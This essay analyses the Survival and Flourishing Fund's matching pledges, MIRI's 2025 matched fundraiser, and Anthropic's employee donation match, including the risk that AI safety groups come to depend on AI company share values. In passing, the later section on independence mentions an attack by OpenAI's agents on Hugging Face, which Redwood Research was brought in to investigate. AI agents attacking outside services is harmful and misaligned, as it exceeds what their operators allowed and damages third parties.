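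An applicant can receive matching money without reaching its target. After each quarter, it sends SFF copies of its donor acknowledgements, SFF checks them, and the funder pays the matching share. However, SFF sets a minimum matching payment of $10,000 per quarter, which could matter to the smallest grantees, such as the Topos Institute, whose whole pledge was $20,000. Pledges are not legally binding, and the funder has to approve each payment.

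### How asking for a match raises a grant

SFF gives extra weight to applicants that ask for a pledge. It reasons that $100,000 that attracts another $100,000 does more good than $100,000 alone. It describes the calculation in six steps and warns that the steps may change.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one recommender has $200,000 to divide between Beta and a second group, Gamma, which has not asked for a match. The recommender thinks the first dollar to either group is worth 1 point. The value of each further dollar to that group falls steadily and reaches zero at $200,000, so once a group has received $100,000, the next dollar is worth half a point.

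| Step | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divides the money, ignoring matching | Beta and Gamma get $100,000 each |
| 2 | Works out the value of each grant | 100,000 × 0.75 = 75,000 points each |
| 3 | Adds the donations needed to claim the pledge, and values the total | Beta has $100,000 + $32,500 = $132,500, worth 88,609 points |
| 4 | Divides step 3 by step 2 to get the leverage multiplier | 88,609 ÷ 75,000 = 1.18 for Beta; 1 for Gamma |
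| 5 | Multiplies each value function by its multiplier | Beta's first dollar is now worth 1.18 points |
| 6 | Divides the money again | Beta gets $108,300 and Gamma $91,700 |

Asking for a match gained Beta $8,300 at Gamma's expense. But Beta could have had $100,000 for certain, and now only $35,000 is certain. The other $73,300 depends on Beta raising $36,650 from donors.

Step 3 in the table assumes that Beta claims its whole pledge, but SFF also takes into account the share it expects an applicant to claim. If it expected Beta to claim two thirds of the $65,000, Beta would end up with $100,000 including the donations, and its multiplier would be 1. If it expected a lower share, following the steps literally would penalise Beta for asking, though SFF tells applicants that asking gives them more weight.

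A lower match rate raises the multiplier because Beta needs more outside money to claim each dollar. In the next table, the largest possible pledge stays at $100,000 and Beta again claims everything.

| Match rate | Donations needed to claim $65,000 | Multiplier | Beta's new recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | $32,500 | 1.18 | $108,300 |
| 1x | $65,000 | 1.29 | $112,800 |
| 0.25x | $260,000 | 1.33 | $114,300 |

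Lowering the match rate from 1x to 0.25x quadruples the money Beta has to raise but gains it only $1,500 more, because this recommender sees no use for money beyond $200,000. If the recommender thought Beta could use $500,000, the lower rate would pay better.

Step 3 of the calculation is weak because all the outside money needed to claim the pledge is counted as money the pledge raised. If Beta's donors would have given their $32,500 anyway, Beta would have had $132,500 with an ordinary grant. The pledge would have added nothing, and the right multiplier would be 1. An applicant that already expects large gifts therefore has the most to gain from asking for a pledge. It gets the extra weight with little risk of losing the money.

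### The pledges of 2025 and 2026

SFF recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, well above the $10 million to $20 million it had estimated. Matching money made up $9.71 million, or 28%, of the total. SFF's list of 29 pledges accounts for $8.83 million of the matching money. The other $0.88 million was in speculation grants that SFF had already awarded but would pay only if the recipients raised outside money.

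| Match rate | Pledges | Amount pledged | Donations needed to claim it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25x | 4 | $2,273,000 | $9,092,000 |
| 0.75x | 1 | $206,000 | $275,000 |
| 1x | 22 | $5,775,000 | $5,775,000 |
| 1.5x or 3x | 2 | $576,000 | $294,000 |
| Total | 29 | $8,830,000 | $15,436,000 |

Most applicants chose 1x, which SFF suggests as the default. The four that chose 0.25x were the Centre for the Governance of AI, FAR.AI, the Effective Institutions Project and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. These four account for well over half of the outside money the programme called for.

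The Survival and Flourishing Fund continued the programme in its 2026 round and described it in much the same terms. The fund planned to give $20 million to $40 million, including new rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, and named Tallinn as the funder. The round has since finished and came to $64 million, including $29 million from Dustin Moskovitz, according to Manifund's list of funders.

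Moskovitz's arrival could change which gifts count, because SFF does not match money that comes directly or indirectly from a round's own funders. If that rule still applies, a grant from Coefficient Giving, which Moskovitz mostly funds, may no longer count toward a matching pledge from the 2026 round. Pledges would then be harder to fill, but groups could no longer fill them with large grants they were going to receive anyway.

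### Which donations count

SFF's main test is when the money arrives. It doesn't ask why the donor gave.

| Gift | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Received after the application but before SFF announces the pledge | No |
| Promised before the announcement, received after it | Yes |
| Given by someone who has never heard of the pledge | Yes |
| Promised before the deadline, received after it | No |
| First instalment of a gift over several years, received in time | Yes, but not the later instalments |
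| From Tallinn, or from an organisation he funds | No |

Companies, foundations and very rich donors all qualify, as well as people who give $50. FAR.AI, for example, needed $2,876,000 from others by 30 September 2026 to claim its full $719,000 pledge, and it had secured over $30 million in commitments from several large funders in 2025. If a tenth of that $30 million reached it from eligible funders in time, it could claim the full pledge without any donor giving more than they had already committed.

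The match is therefore conditional on outside donations but may not be the reason anyone makes them. A donor who gives $1,000 to a group with an unfilled 1x pledge still brings in another $1,000 from Tallinn, even if they would have given the same amount without the match. Donations that would have happened anyway are a bigger problem for SFF, because it gives applicants extra weight for attracting them.

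How well the rules work depends on which of SFF's aims you consider. SFF wants to encourage donors who would like to give more, but the pledge can't encourage someone who doesn't know about it. It also wants to diversify funding, and a planned grant from an existing supporter doesn't bring the group any new supporters.

SFF also wants to defer somewhat to other donors about how much a group should receive, and the loose rules make sense for that purpose. Someone who gives without knowing about a match has presumably decided that the group deserves the money, while someone who gives because of the match may just be attracted by the offer. If SFF counted only gifts that the match had caused, it would exclude its best evidence of what other donors think.

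The rules are also practical, because SFF can check when a cheque arrived but not what the donor would have done without a match. If it asked, donors and recipients would quickly learn which answer secured the match.

As a side effect, the timing rule rewards delay. A group waiting for SFF's decision in the summer has reason to ask a generous donor to wait until the autumn, because SFF may match a gift received in October but not one received in August. The group then has to manage without the money for two months.

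SFF suggests that applicants who want to broaden their support exclude existing donors from their match. But SFF's public list of pledges shows only the amount, rate and deadline, so donors can't see who is excluded or how much of a pledge is left. Recipients can disclose some of this themselves. AI Safety Camp, a training programme with a $110,000 pledge, later told donors that it could still match $50,000.

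The Survival and Flourishing Fund also guides donors without offering a match. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends funding beyond what Tallinn provided. A donor who trusts the recommenders can use it to choose a group, then check separately whether that group has a pledge.

### MIRI's appeal

MIRI worked mainly on technical research during its matching drives of the 2010s and until about 2022. It now tries to warn the public and governments about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and argues that countries should agree to stop companies from building it. It also has a team working on how such an agreement could be enforced. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, published the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

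MIRI (2025) set a fundraising target of $6 million by 31 December, made up of $4.4 million from donors and $1.6 million from SFF. MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026 and wanted two years' spending, or $16 million, in reserve. It expected to have $10 million at the end of 2025 if it raised nothing, so it needed $6 million more.

The appeal gave a rough budget for 2026 of $2.6 million for operations, $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which at MIRI is now mostly on governance. It also gave the range of MIRI's yearly spending since 2019, from $5.4 million to $7.7 million. A donor could see from these figures that MIRI was in no danger of closing, since it already had enough money for 15 months.

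It was harder to tell what an extra gift would pay for. MIRI was unsure whether it would hire one or two people for its communications team or many more, and said this depended partly on money. It also had a higher target of $10 million, for faster hiring and more experiments. In its 2015 drive, MIRI had listed what it would do at each target, but it did not do so for these.

MIRI told donors that it would receive SFF's money only if donations matched it, a point it had usually left out of its earlier matching drives. It didn't explain where the money would go otherwise.

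### A slow December

The drive started badly. Near the end of the month, *Alexander Mueller's Shortform* (Mueller, 2025), a series of brief posts on LessWrong, put the total at only $547,024, half of it matching money. A projection in the discussion had donations reaching $368,000 by the deadline, which would have cost MIRI more than $1.2 million of the match. Judging from the arithmetic, the projection was probably written around 23 December.

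One reader called this "borderline catastrophic", gave about $1,000 and posted about the fundraiser on Twitter. Another found it odd that MIRI wasn't promoting the fundraiser more, and guessed that MIRI might have funders ready to step in.

Then donations rose sharply. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) gives the final figures.

| Period | Donations | Share |
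|---|---|---|
| Before 25 December | $514,853 | 29% |
| 25 to 30 December | $705,157 | 39% |
| 31 December | $582,427 | 32% |
| Total | $1,802,437 | 100% |

MIRI credited donors who "rallied in the final stretch" to secure the whole match. The match probably did prompt some of the late giving, and the low total may have helped by alarming people. But 31 December is also the last day for American donors to make gifts that are tax-deductible for that year. Many charities see a rush then even without a match, so the straight-line projection was always likely to be too low.

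About 350 people gave. The 195 new donors supplied 38% of the money, an average of about $3,500 each, and the 155 returning donors averaged about $7,200. This fits SFF's aim of broadening support, but MIRI might well have attracted new donors without a match, since it had just published a bestseller and had not run a fundraiser since 2019.

With SFF's money, the drive raised about $3.4 million, or 57% of the goal. MIRI described this as its largest fundraiser ever.

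### Three figures for one match

Donors who compared MIRI's figures with SFF's would have found three different sizes for the match. SFF recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, listing $215,000 as a speculation grant and the remaining $1,392,000 as a 1x pledge. In its appeal, MIRI rounded the whole recommendation to $1.6 million. In its later summary, it used both the rounded and exact amounts, so the total raised is $3,402,437 in one place and $3,409,437 in another.

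It remains unclear whether the $215,000 was conditional. If SFF had already paid it outright, donors needed to give only $1,392,000 to release the rest, and MIRI overstated the match by $215,000.

SFF's totals suggest that MIRI was right to include its $215,000 speculation grant. SFF made $0.88 million of its speculation grants conditional on outside money. Under its rules, it deducts a speculation grant from an applicant's matching money only when no standard grant is left to deduct it from. Only 12 organisations in the round, including MIRI, were in that position. The other 11 received $835,000 in speculation grants, which is less than $0.88 million. Assuming SFF's figures are consistent, at least part of MIRI's grant must therefore have been conditional, and most likely all of it was. MIRI also appears to have asked for a baseline of zero, which would have put its entire grant at risk.

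The donation total also changed. In January 2026 MIRI counted just over $1.6 million. It later added cheques posted before the deadline, employers' matches, grants from donor-advised funds and other gifts that arrived in the first months of 2026 but that MIRI recorded under December.

This is normal bookkeeping, but SFF matches only money that the recipient has received by the deadline, so the sum that counted towards the match was probably closer to the January figure than to $1.8 million. If so, MIRI only just filled the match.

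### Where the unclaimed money would have gone

Someone who works part time for SFF wrote under Mueller's post that if the drive fell short, SFF would return the unclaimed matching money to Tallinn. The commenter considered the match "pretty counterfactual".

The same person guessed that if MIRI hadn't requested a match, SFF would have given it "less, but not a lot less". So most of the $1.6 million was available as an ordinary grant, and it became conditional because MIRI asked for a matching pledge. By December the match was real, but donors were largely being asked to secure money that MIRI had put at risk.

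GiveWell had worried about sponsors imposing such conditions, but here the recipient had an incentive to arrange one. This isn't necessarily bad, since a donor who thinks MIRI should have to show it has other supporters may prefer a pledge to a standard grant. But a donor who simply wants MIRI to have the money would have done better with the standard grant, even if it was slightly smaller.

Tallinn, who has supported MIRI since at least 2010, could also have given it money later, because SFF lets its funders make grants outside the S-Process. But the part-timer thought a failed drive would make SFF less keen to fund MIRI in future. If so, MIRI could have lost future SFF funding as well as the unclaimed matching money.

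Finally, it is unclear what Tallinn would have done with the money MIRI failed to claim. SFF's budget is flexible, so that money did not automatically go to another applicant. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that the main rounds of late 2022, 2023 and 2024 all exceeded their estimates, as the 2025 round did. This suggests that Tallinn gives more when he sees good applications. If so, less of the unclaimed money would have gone to other AI safety groups straight away, though he might still have given it to similar groups a year or two later.

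### What a $100 gift to MIRI released

The earlier formula, r × p × q × (1 − v), gives the value of a match at different points in the drive. The match rate r was 1. Suppose a donor thinks there is an 80% chance that MIRI would never have received the unclaimed money, so q is 0.8, and that Tallinn's other uses for it would have been three quarters as good, so v is 0.75. The chance that the drive would fall short without this gift, p, changed quickly, and the table's figures for it are guesses.

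| When the donor gives $100 | p | Expected match | Value after allowing for other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 23 December, with about $273,000 in visible donations | 0.7 | $56 | $14 |
| Morning of 31 December, about $387,000 short on the final count | 0.4 | $32 | $8 |
| After the match is full | 0 | $0 | $0 |

Even around 23 December, the extra $56 for MIRI was worth only $14 to a donor who valued Tallinn's other choices nearly as highly as MIRI. A donor who thought MIRI far better than anything else Tallinn might fund could set v close to zero and count nearly the whole $56.

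In hindsight, p was probably zero for almost everyone. By the final count, donors gave about $195,000 more than they needed to fill the match, so if any one donor who gave less than that had given nothing, MIRI would still have received the full match from Tallinn. The January count makes this less certain. If eligible donations exceeded the cap by only a few thousand dollars, a $10,000 gift could have released part of the match.

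A gift could also affect how much other people gave, because they were watching the drive closely. Someone who gave $1,000 and told their followers that the match was in danger may have raised much more than the match on their own gift. A quiet gift of $50,000 on 10 December would have made the drive look more successful and given others less reason to worry.

### The gifts that came afterwards

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete the $6 million goal. Soon afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million. Including the December drive, MIRI had raised about $16.3 million, 89% of it from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the anonymous donor.

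On the January count, MIRI was about $2.8 million short of its goal, which was close to the size of the anonymous gift. If the donor would have covered any shortfall, another $10,000 in December would have reduced the later gift by $10,000 and left MIRI's total unchanged. Nobody could have allowed for this at the time, since MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money and said that the donor had approached it.

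After Moskovitz's gift, MIRI had roughly $26 million in reserve, which would cover more than three years' spending at the planned rate. It had wanted $16 million. Someone who gave $500 in December to help MIRI reach a safe level of reserves found within weeks that the reserves were well above that level. MIRI can use the money to grow faster, and it said the gifts would make it more confident about hiring. But an additional dollar was almost certainly worth less to MIRI in February than it had seemed in December.

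### The request for a list of results

When MIRI posted its appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over the past several years. The reader understood that MIRI kept some research secret because it might be dangerous, but suggested that MIRI describe the rest and, for the secret projects, at least give the type of work, the hours spent and whether they were still running.

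Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that secrecy was not the main reason. MIRI publishes some outputs in some years, and some budget figures, but it wants the freedom to try many unusual things that each have a small chance of working, without justifying every one. He said donors who want to buy a specific, known product, rather than fund such attempts, should give MIRI less.

The answer was candid and let some readers rule themselves out as donors, but it didn't address the request well. A donor who is happy to fund long shots still needs to know how many MIRI has tried, what they cost and whether any succeeded. The reader made much the same point, noting that other groups with varied projects answer such questions, and asked which projects had succeeded, which had failed, and how MIRI could tell.

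Sabien then gave his own view, which he stressed was not MIRI's official position. He counted the book and MIRI's earlier theoretical work on agents (systems that pursue goals) as clear successes. He thought an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. MIRI's spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, so the push was presumably expensive, though he gave no cost for it.

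As with the institute's papers in 2011, donors learned about the result only because somebody asked. They would have learned more from a page listing MIRI's five or six largest projects since 2019, with a cost and a verdict for each, and such a page would not have restricted what MIRI tried next.

### MIRI's leaders among the recommenders

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, and Soares were two of the six Main Track recommenders in 2025. MIRI received one of the largest recommendations in the round, but very little of that money came from the Main Track, so the conflict of interest is less serious than it looks.

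| Source of the recommendation | Amount for MIRI |
|---|---|
| Main Track | $46,000 |
| Freedom Track | $1,561,000 |
| Fairness Track | $0 |
| Simulated average recommender | $0 |
| Total | $1,607,000 |

The Freedom Track supplied 97% of the grant. Its three recommenders were Zvi Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and one who chose to remain anonymous. The S-Process is designed to let a few enthusiastic recommenders produce a grant like this. The simulated average gave MIRI zero, which suggests that enthusiasm for it was not widespread. SFF marks recommendations that a recommender wants to disown publicly, and it did not mark MIRI's.

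SFF did not say in the announcement how it handles recommenders who run an organization applying for funding. Bourgon and Soares may have entered nothing for MIRI, or SFF may have ignored what they entered. The small sum from the Main Track, $46,000, is consistent with either possibility, and it may also have come entirely from the other four recommenders in that track.

A rule against scoring one's own organisation would not entirely remove the conflict, because the recommenders discuss applications with one another and a low score for a rival can leave more money for everyone else. Some ties were less direct. SFF recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program and named MIRI as the charity that would receive half of it, presumably on the programme's behalf. The Main Track supplied $251,000 of that, more than any other source.

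None of this shows that Bourgon or Soares did anything improper. Open Philanthropy had similar ties when it funded the Future of Life Institute's grants in 2015, but it published a list of them. SFF lets its recommenders publish their own value functions, so Bourgon and Soares could disclose what they entered for MIRI at any time. But donors can't check whether the anonymous member of the Freedom Track has any connection to MIRI.

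## Anthropic's match of its employees' donations

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, matches its employees' gifts to charity, and both the employee and the company give shares instead of cash. Those shares were hard to sell until Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, the program could send tens of billions of dollars to charity.

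### The terms of the match

In 2022 Anthropic's job advertisements listed a 3x match on donations of up to half of an employee's equity grant, the shares they receive as part of their pay. By early 2025 its careers page listed a 1x match for new staff on up to a quarter of the grant. Longer-serving employees kept the 3x rate. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* quotes the company's matching plan, which sets the 1x rate for anyone whose offer letter came on or after 17 May 2024.

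Suppose two employees each own 100,000 shares from their grants, and each gives the most that Anthropic will match. The table uses four share prices from 2026, adjusted for a ten-for-one split in September.

| | 3x on up to half | 1x on up to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Employee gives | 50,000 shares | 25,000 shares |
| Anthropic adds | 150,000 shares | 25,000 shares |
| Total gift | 200,000 shares | 50,000 shares |
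| Value at $25.91 (February) | $5.2m | $1.3m |
| Value at $83 (IPO price) | $16.6m | $4.2m |
| Value at $97.17 (close on 19 November, the first day of trading) | $19.4m | $4.9m |
| Value at $87.64 (close on 23 November) | $17.5m | $4.4m |

The first employee gives up twice as many shares as the second, and charity receives four times as many. Charity would receive less if either employee sold the shares and donated the cash, because the plan matches only shares. The plan gives neither employee a reason to donate more than the limit, since Anthropic doesn't match shares above it.

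Anthropic makes its matching donations in Class N shares, which carry no vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares otherwise have the same rights as ordinary shares and generally convert into them when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. A charity that plans to sell its shares therefore loses little by having no vote.

### The founders' pledge and the company's own fund

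News reports often discuss the match together with two other promises. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes all three. The values below use the price on 23 November.

| Source | Shares | Value | Who chooses the recipients |
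|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pledged shares and the match | About 800m | $70bn | Employees |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847m | $74bn | Anthropic |
| Founders' pledge | About 1,350m | $118bn | Each founder |

The founders' pledge is the largest and least certain. Anthropic's listing documents call the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force, and the founders haven't decided when, how much or to whom they will give. They also can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the IPO.

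Anthropic owns the Public Benefit Fund outright. The company says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it chose a limited liability company over a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving, including direct payments to people. The board may add another 2% of the company's shares each time its value rises 50% above a baseline. If the baseline is the IPO price, as TechCrunch reported, the first addition could come at $124.50 a share.

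### Whether the match brings in new money

The Singularity Institute's matches had one cap for all donors, but under Anthropic's plan each employee has a separate limit. If an employee gives nothing, the company doesn't issue the matching shares. In the earlier formula, p and q are both close to 1, and a 3x match brings in about three dollars for each dollar given.

Shareholders bear the cost of the match, as Weinberg describes in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, because issuing new shares reduces their portion of the company. If Anthropic matches all that TechCrunch estimates employees have pledged, it will issue about 560 million shares, or 3.3% of the company.

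Some of those shareholders already planned to give the money away. The founders own about 10% of Anthropic and have pledged to donate 80% of that, and the Public Benefit Fund holds another 5%, so about 13 cents of each matching dollar comes from money already meant for good causes. For a donor who values those causes equally, v is 0.13, and the 3x match is worth about $2.60 per dollar given. The matches in MIRI's drives were probably worth far less.

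### When employees can give

Anthropic recorded an expense of $2 billion to match shares that employees donated in August 2026, before the IPO. It paid the match in October with about 28 million Class N shares, according to a footnote Protos found in the listing documents. At the board's valuation of $71.43 a share, employees gave about $670 million (9 million shares) if every donor was matched at 3x, or $2 billion (28 million shares) if every donor was matched at 1x. Together, the August gifts and their match were worth between $2.7 billion and $4 billion. That is several times what AI safety funders gave in all of 2025, but the gifts and match were for causes of every kind.

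Most of the pledged shares will take longer. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until the spring of 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, employees can sell 10% of their shares on the day of the IPO and another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, they must set the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days.

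Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists the dates on which the company's restrictions on share sales ease. According to the prospectus issued before final pricing, up to 1.6 billion shares could come onto the market in the first 76 days, up to 1.7 billion more after the annual results, and up to 3 billion more by mid-May 2027. These figures include shares held by directors and some outside investors. Anthropic warned investors that such sales could lower the share price. Employees may therefore get the chance to donate most of their shares just as many other holders are selling.

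### Gifts that have not yet reached a charity

Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds, the accounts that let a donor give now and choose the charities later.

Suppose an early employee gives 50,000 shares to an account in June 2027. The gift is final, and the employee can claim a tax deduction for that year. Anthropic adds its matching 150,000 shares weeks or months later. The provider may sell the shares at once or keep them, in which case the account's value continues to change with Anthropic's share price. In 2030 the employee recommends a $1 million grant to a safety group, which receives its first money three years after newspapers counted the gift.

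The law doesn't require these accounts to pay out a minimum each year, whereas private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their assets. Outsiders can also see less about these accounts than about foundations. Anthropic's financial accounts show what the match cost. The provider's Form 990 lists the charities it paid and gives combined totals for its accounts, but it doesn't link a grant to the person who recommended it. A safety group's list of donors might name only the provider.

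There are decent reasons for the delay and the privacy. A person who unexpectedly has $17 million to give away should probably take more than a week to choose the recipients. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that once people learn of such a fortune, anyone who can find the owner's email address or phone number will be "knocking down their door".

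It is unclear how long the money will stay in the accounts. Adam Nash, who runs the account provider Daffy, expects young AI workers to give quickly, though his company benefits when they open accounts. The historian Benjamin Soskis also sees reasons for urgency this time, but thinks few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes.

### Why the estimates differ so much

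Published figures for Anthropic's charitable money range from millions to hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly because they cover different things and are based on different share prices.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $90m a year | A guess from early 2025 at giving by staff and founders, before any match |
| $112bn | The founders' pledge alone, at the IPO price |
| $156bn | The Public Benefit Fund, employees' pledges and the match, at $95 a share |
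| $144bn | The same three items at $87.64 |
| About $280bn | Roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares, at the IPO price |

The last row uses Anthropic's percentage figure for all the shares it expects to go to the "public good", as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

The guess from early 2025 looks far too low now, but its reasoning was sound. It was based on the assumptions that Anthropic was worth $60 billion, that staff and founders owned 30% of it, that half of their shares had vested, and that a fifth of these people would give away a fifth of their shares over four years.

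$60bn × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = $360m, or $90m a year

Anthropic is now worth 25 times as much, and about half of its employees take part in the match instead of a fifth. Changing only those two numbers in the old guess raises the four-year total to $22.5 billion, close to TechCrunch's estimate of $23 billion in employee pledges. The agreement is partly luck, since the old guess included the founders and TechCrunch's figure does not, but it shows how much of the difference between the old guess and TechCrunch's estimate comes from the share price.

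TechCrunch also estimated that these pledges would draw $53 billion in matching shares, an average match of 2.3x. That would mean employees on the old 3x terms hold about two thirds of the pledged stock. Early staff will therefore decide where most of the matched money goes, even if newcomers outnumber them.

### How much may reach AI safety

No published estimate breaks down the employees' money by cause. Employees can support any charity, and the Associated Press found that groups working on extreme poverty and animal welfare were already preparing for donations. Some observers expect groups connected to effective altruism to gain the most, which would include much of AI safety but also many other causes.

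If one per cent of the employees' pledges and the match went to AI safety, the field would receive $700 million at the price on 23 November, more than AI safety funders gave in 2025. Spread over ten years, that would be $70 million a year, about twice what SFF allocated in 2025.

Anthropic's own commitments have gone mainly to causes other than AI safety, though they are a poor guide to what its employees will choose. The company has promised $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a scheme that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first $500,000 of the Bay Area money went to a food bank, a toy programme and similar local groups. Anthropic has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but Canelakes counts this as policy spending rather than charity.

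### Depending on the company under study

Safety groups test AI companies' models, investigate their accidents and advise governments on regulating them. If Anthropic's employees become major donors to this work, a group that finds a serious fault in Claude could lower the value of its donors' shares by publishing the finding. For the early employee in the example, a 10% fall in the share price would reduce the gift by about $1.75 million if the account still held the shares.

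This can matter even if nobody threatens the group. Its director may choose to study another company's model instead, and outsiders would find little evidence of a decision not to start a project. The bias could also encourage criticism of OpenAI, because people who own Anthropic shares have less to lose from it.

Stan extends the worry to the whole field, arguing that independent scrutiny of advanced AI increasingly depends on what AI companies are worth. Stan's example is Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds and which OpenAI brought in to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson told the New York Times that he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. Even so,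 the nonprofit has more to give away when Anthropic's shares rise.

Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Both sold shares in April 2026, when the company arranged a sale for existing holders.

One reply is that Anthropic doesn't control the employees' gifts. The company has about 5,300 staff, so if half of them take part, well over 2,000 people will make separate decisions. Once the shares are in a donor-advised fund, the company can't take them back, and an employee who resigns in protest can still recommend grants from the account. This is an advantage over the Public Benefit Fund, where Anthropic makes the decisions itself. Some employees may also want to fund outside criticism because they know the risks well.

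Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI offers some support for this reply, since the superintelligence ban MIRI wants would badly hurt Anthropic's business. But he isn't an Anthropic employee, and groups that want to halt AI development have more reason to doubt that people who chose to work at an AI company will fund them.

Safety groups can also seek money from a wider range of funders. Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger expects plenty of room for other funders. Having many donors makes it easier for a group to risk offending any one of them, but a crash in AI shares could still hit many of them at once. Government grants, such as those from Britain's AI Security Institute, help more with that risk because they don't depend on Anthropic's share price, though a government may have its own reasons to avoid embarrassing a large company.

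### Preparing for a fall in AI shares

Charities have talked more about how to handle a surge in donations. GiveDirectly has raised investment to supply many more mobile phones to the poor households that receive its cash, though it doesn't know how much new money will come. Coefficient Giving wants to spend faster partly because it expects other AI fortunes to follow.

The main precaution among groups linked to effective altruism is to avoid relying too heavily on any one funder, which Shorb says they have learned to do. The lesson comes from the collapse of FTX, because Bankman-Fried had been one of the movement's largest donors. Shorb also sees a large role for mid-sized donors. MIRI aims to hold two years' spending in reserve, which would give it time to find new donors or shrink gradually.

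Donors can reduce the risk by having their account provider sell the shares soon after the gift, so that a later fall in the price doesn't reduce the money set aside. They give up any further gains, but a safety group paying salaries probably needs a predictable sum more than a chance of a larger one.

Small donors have debated whether to give before the new money arrives. Suppose others will give a group $1 million this year and $10 million next year. An extra $100,000 would add 10% to its budget this year but only 1% next year, and giving it this year could pay for the managers the group will need to use the larger sum well. But if Anthropic's shares collapse in the meantime, the group may have hired people it can't keep, and a donor who had held some money back could do more good then.

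If Anthropic's shares fell 70% from their price on 23 November, they would only be back to about their February 2026 price. The early employee's 200,000 shares would still be worth more than $5 million, but a group that had planned its staffing around $17.5 million would have to make deep cuts.
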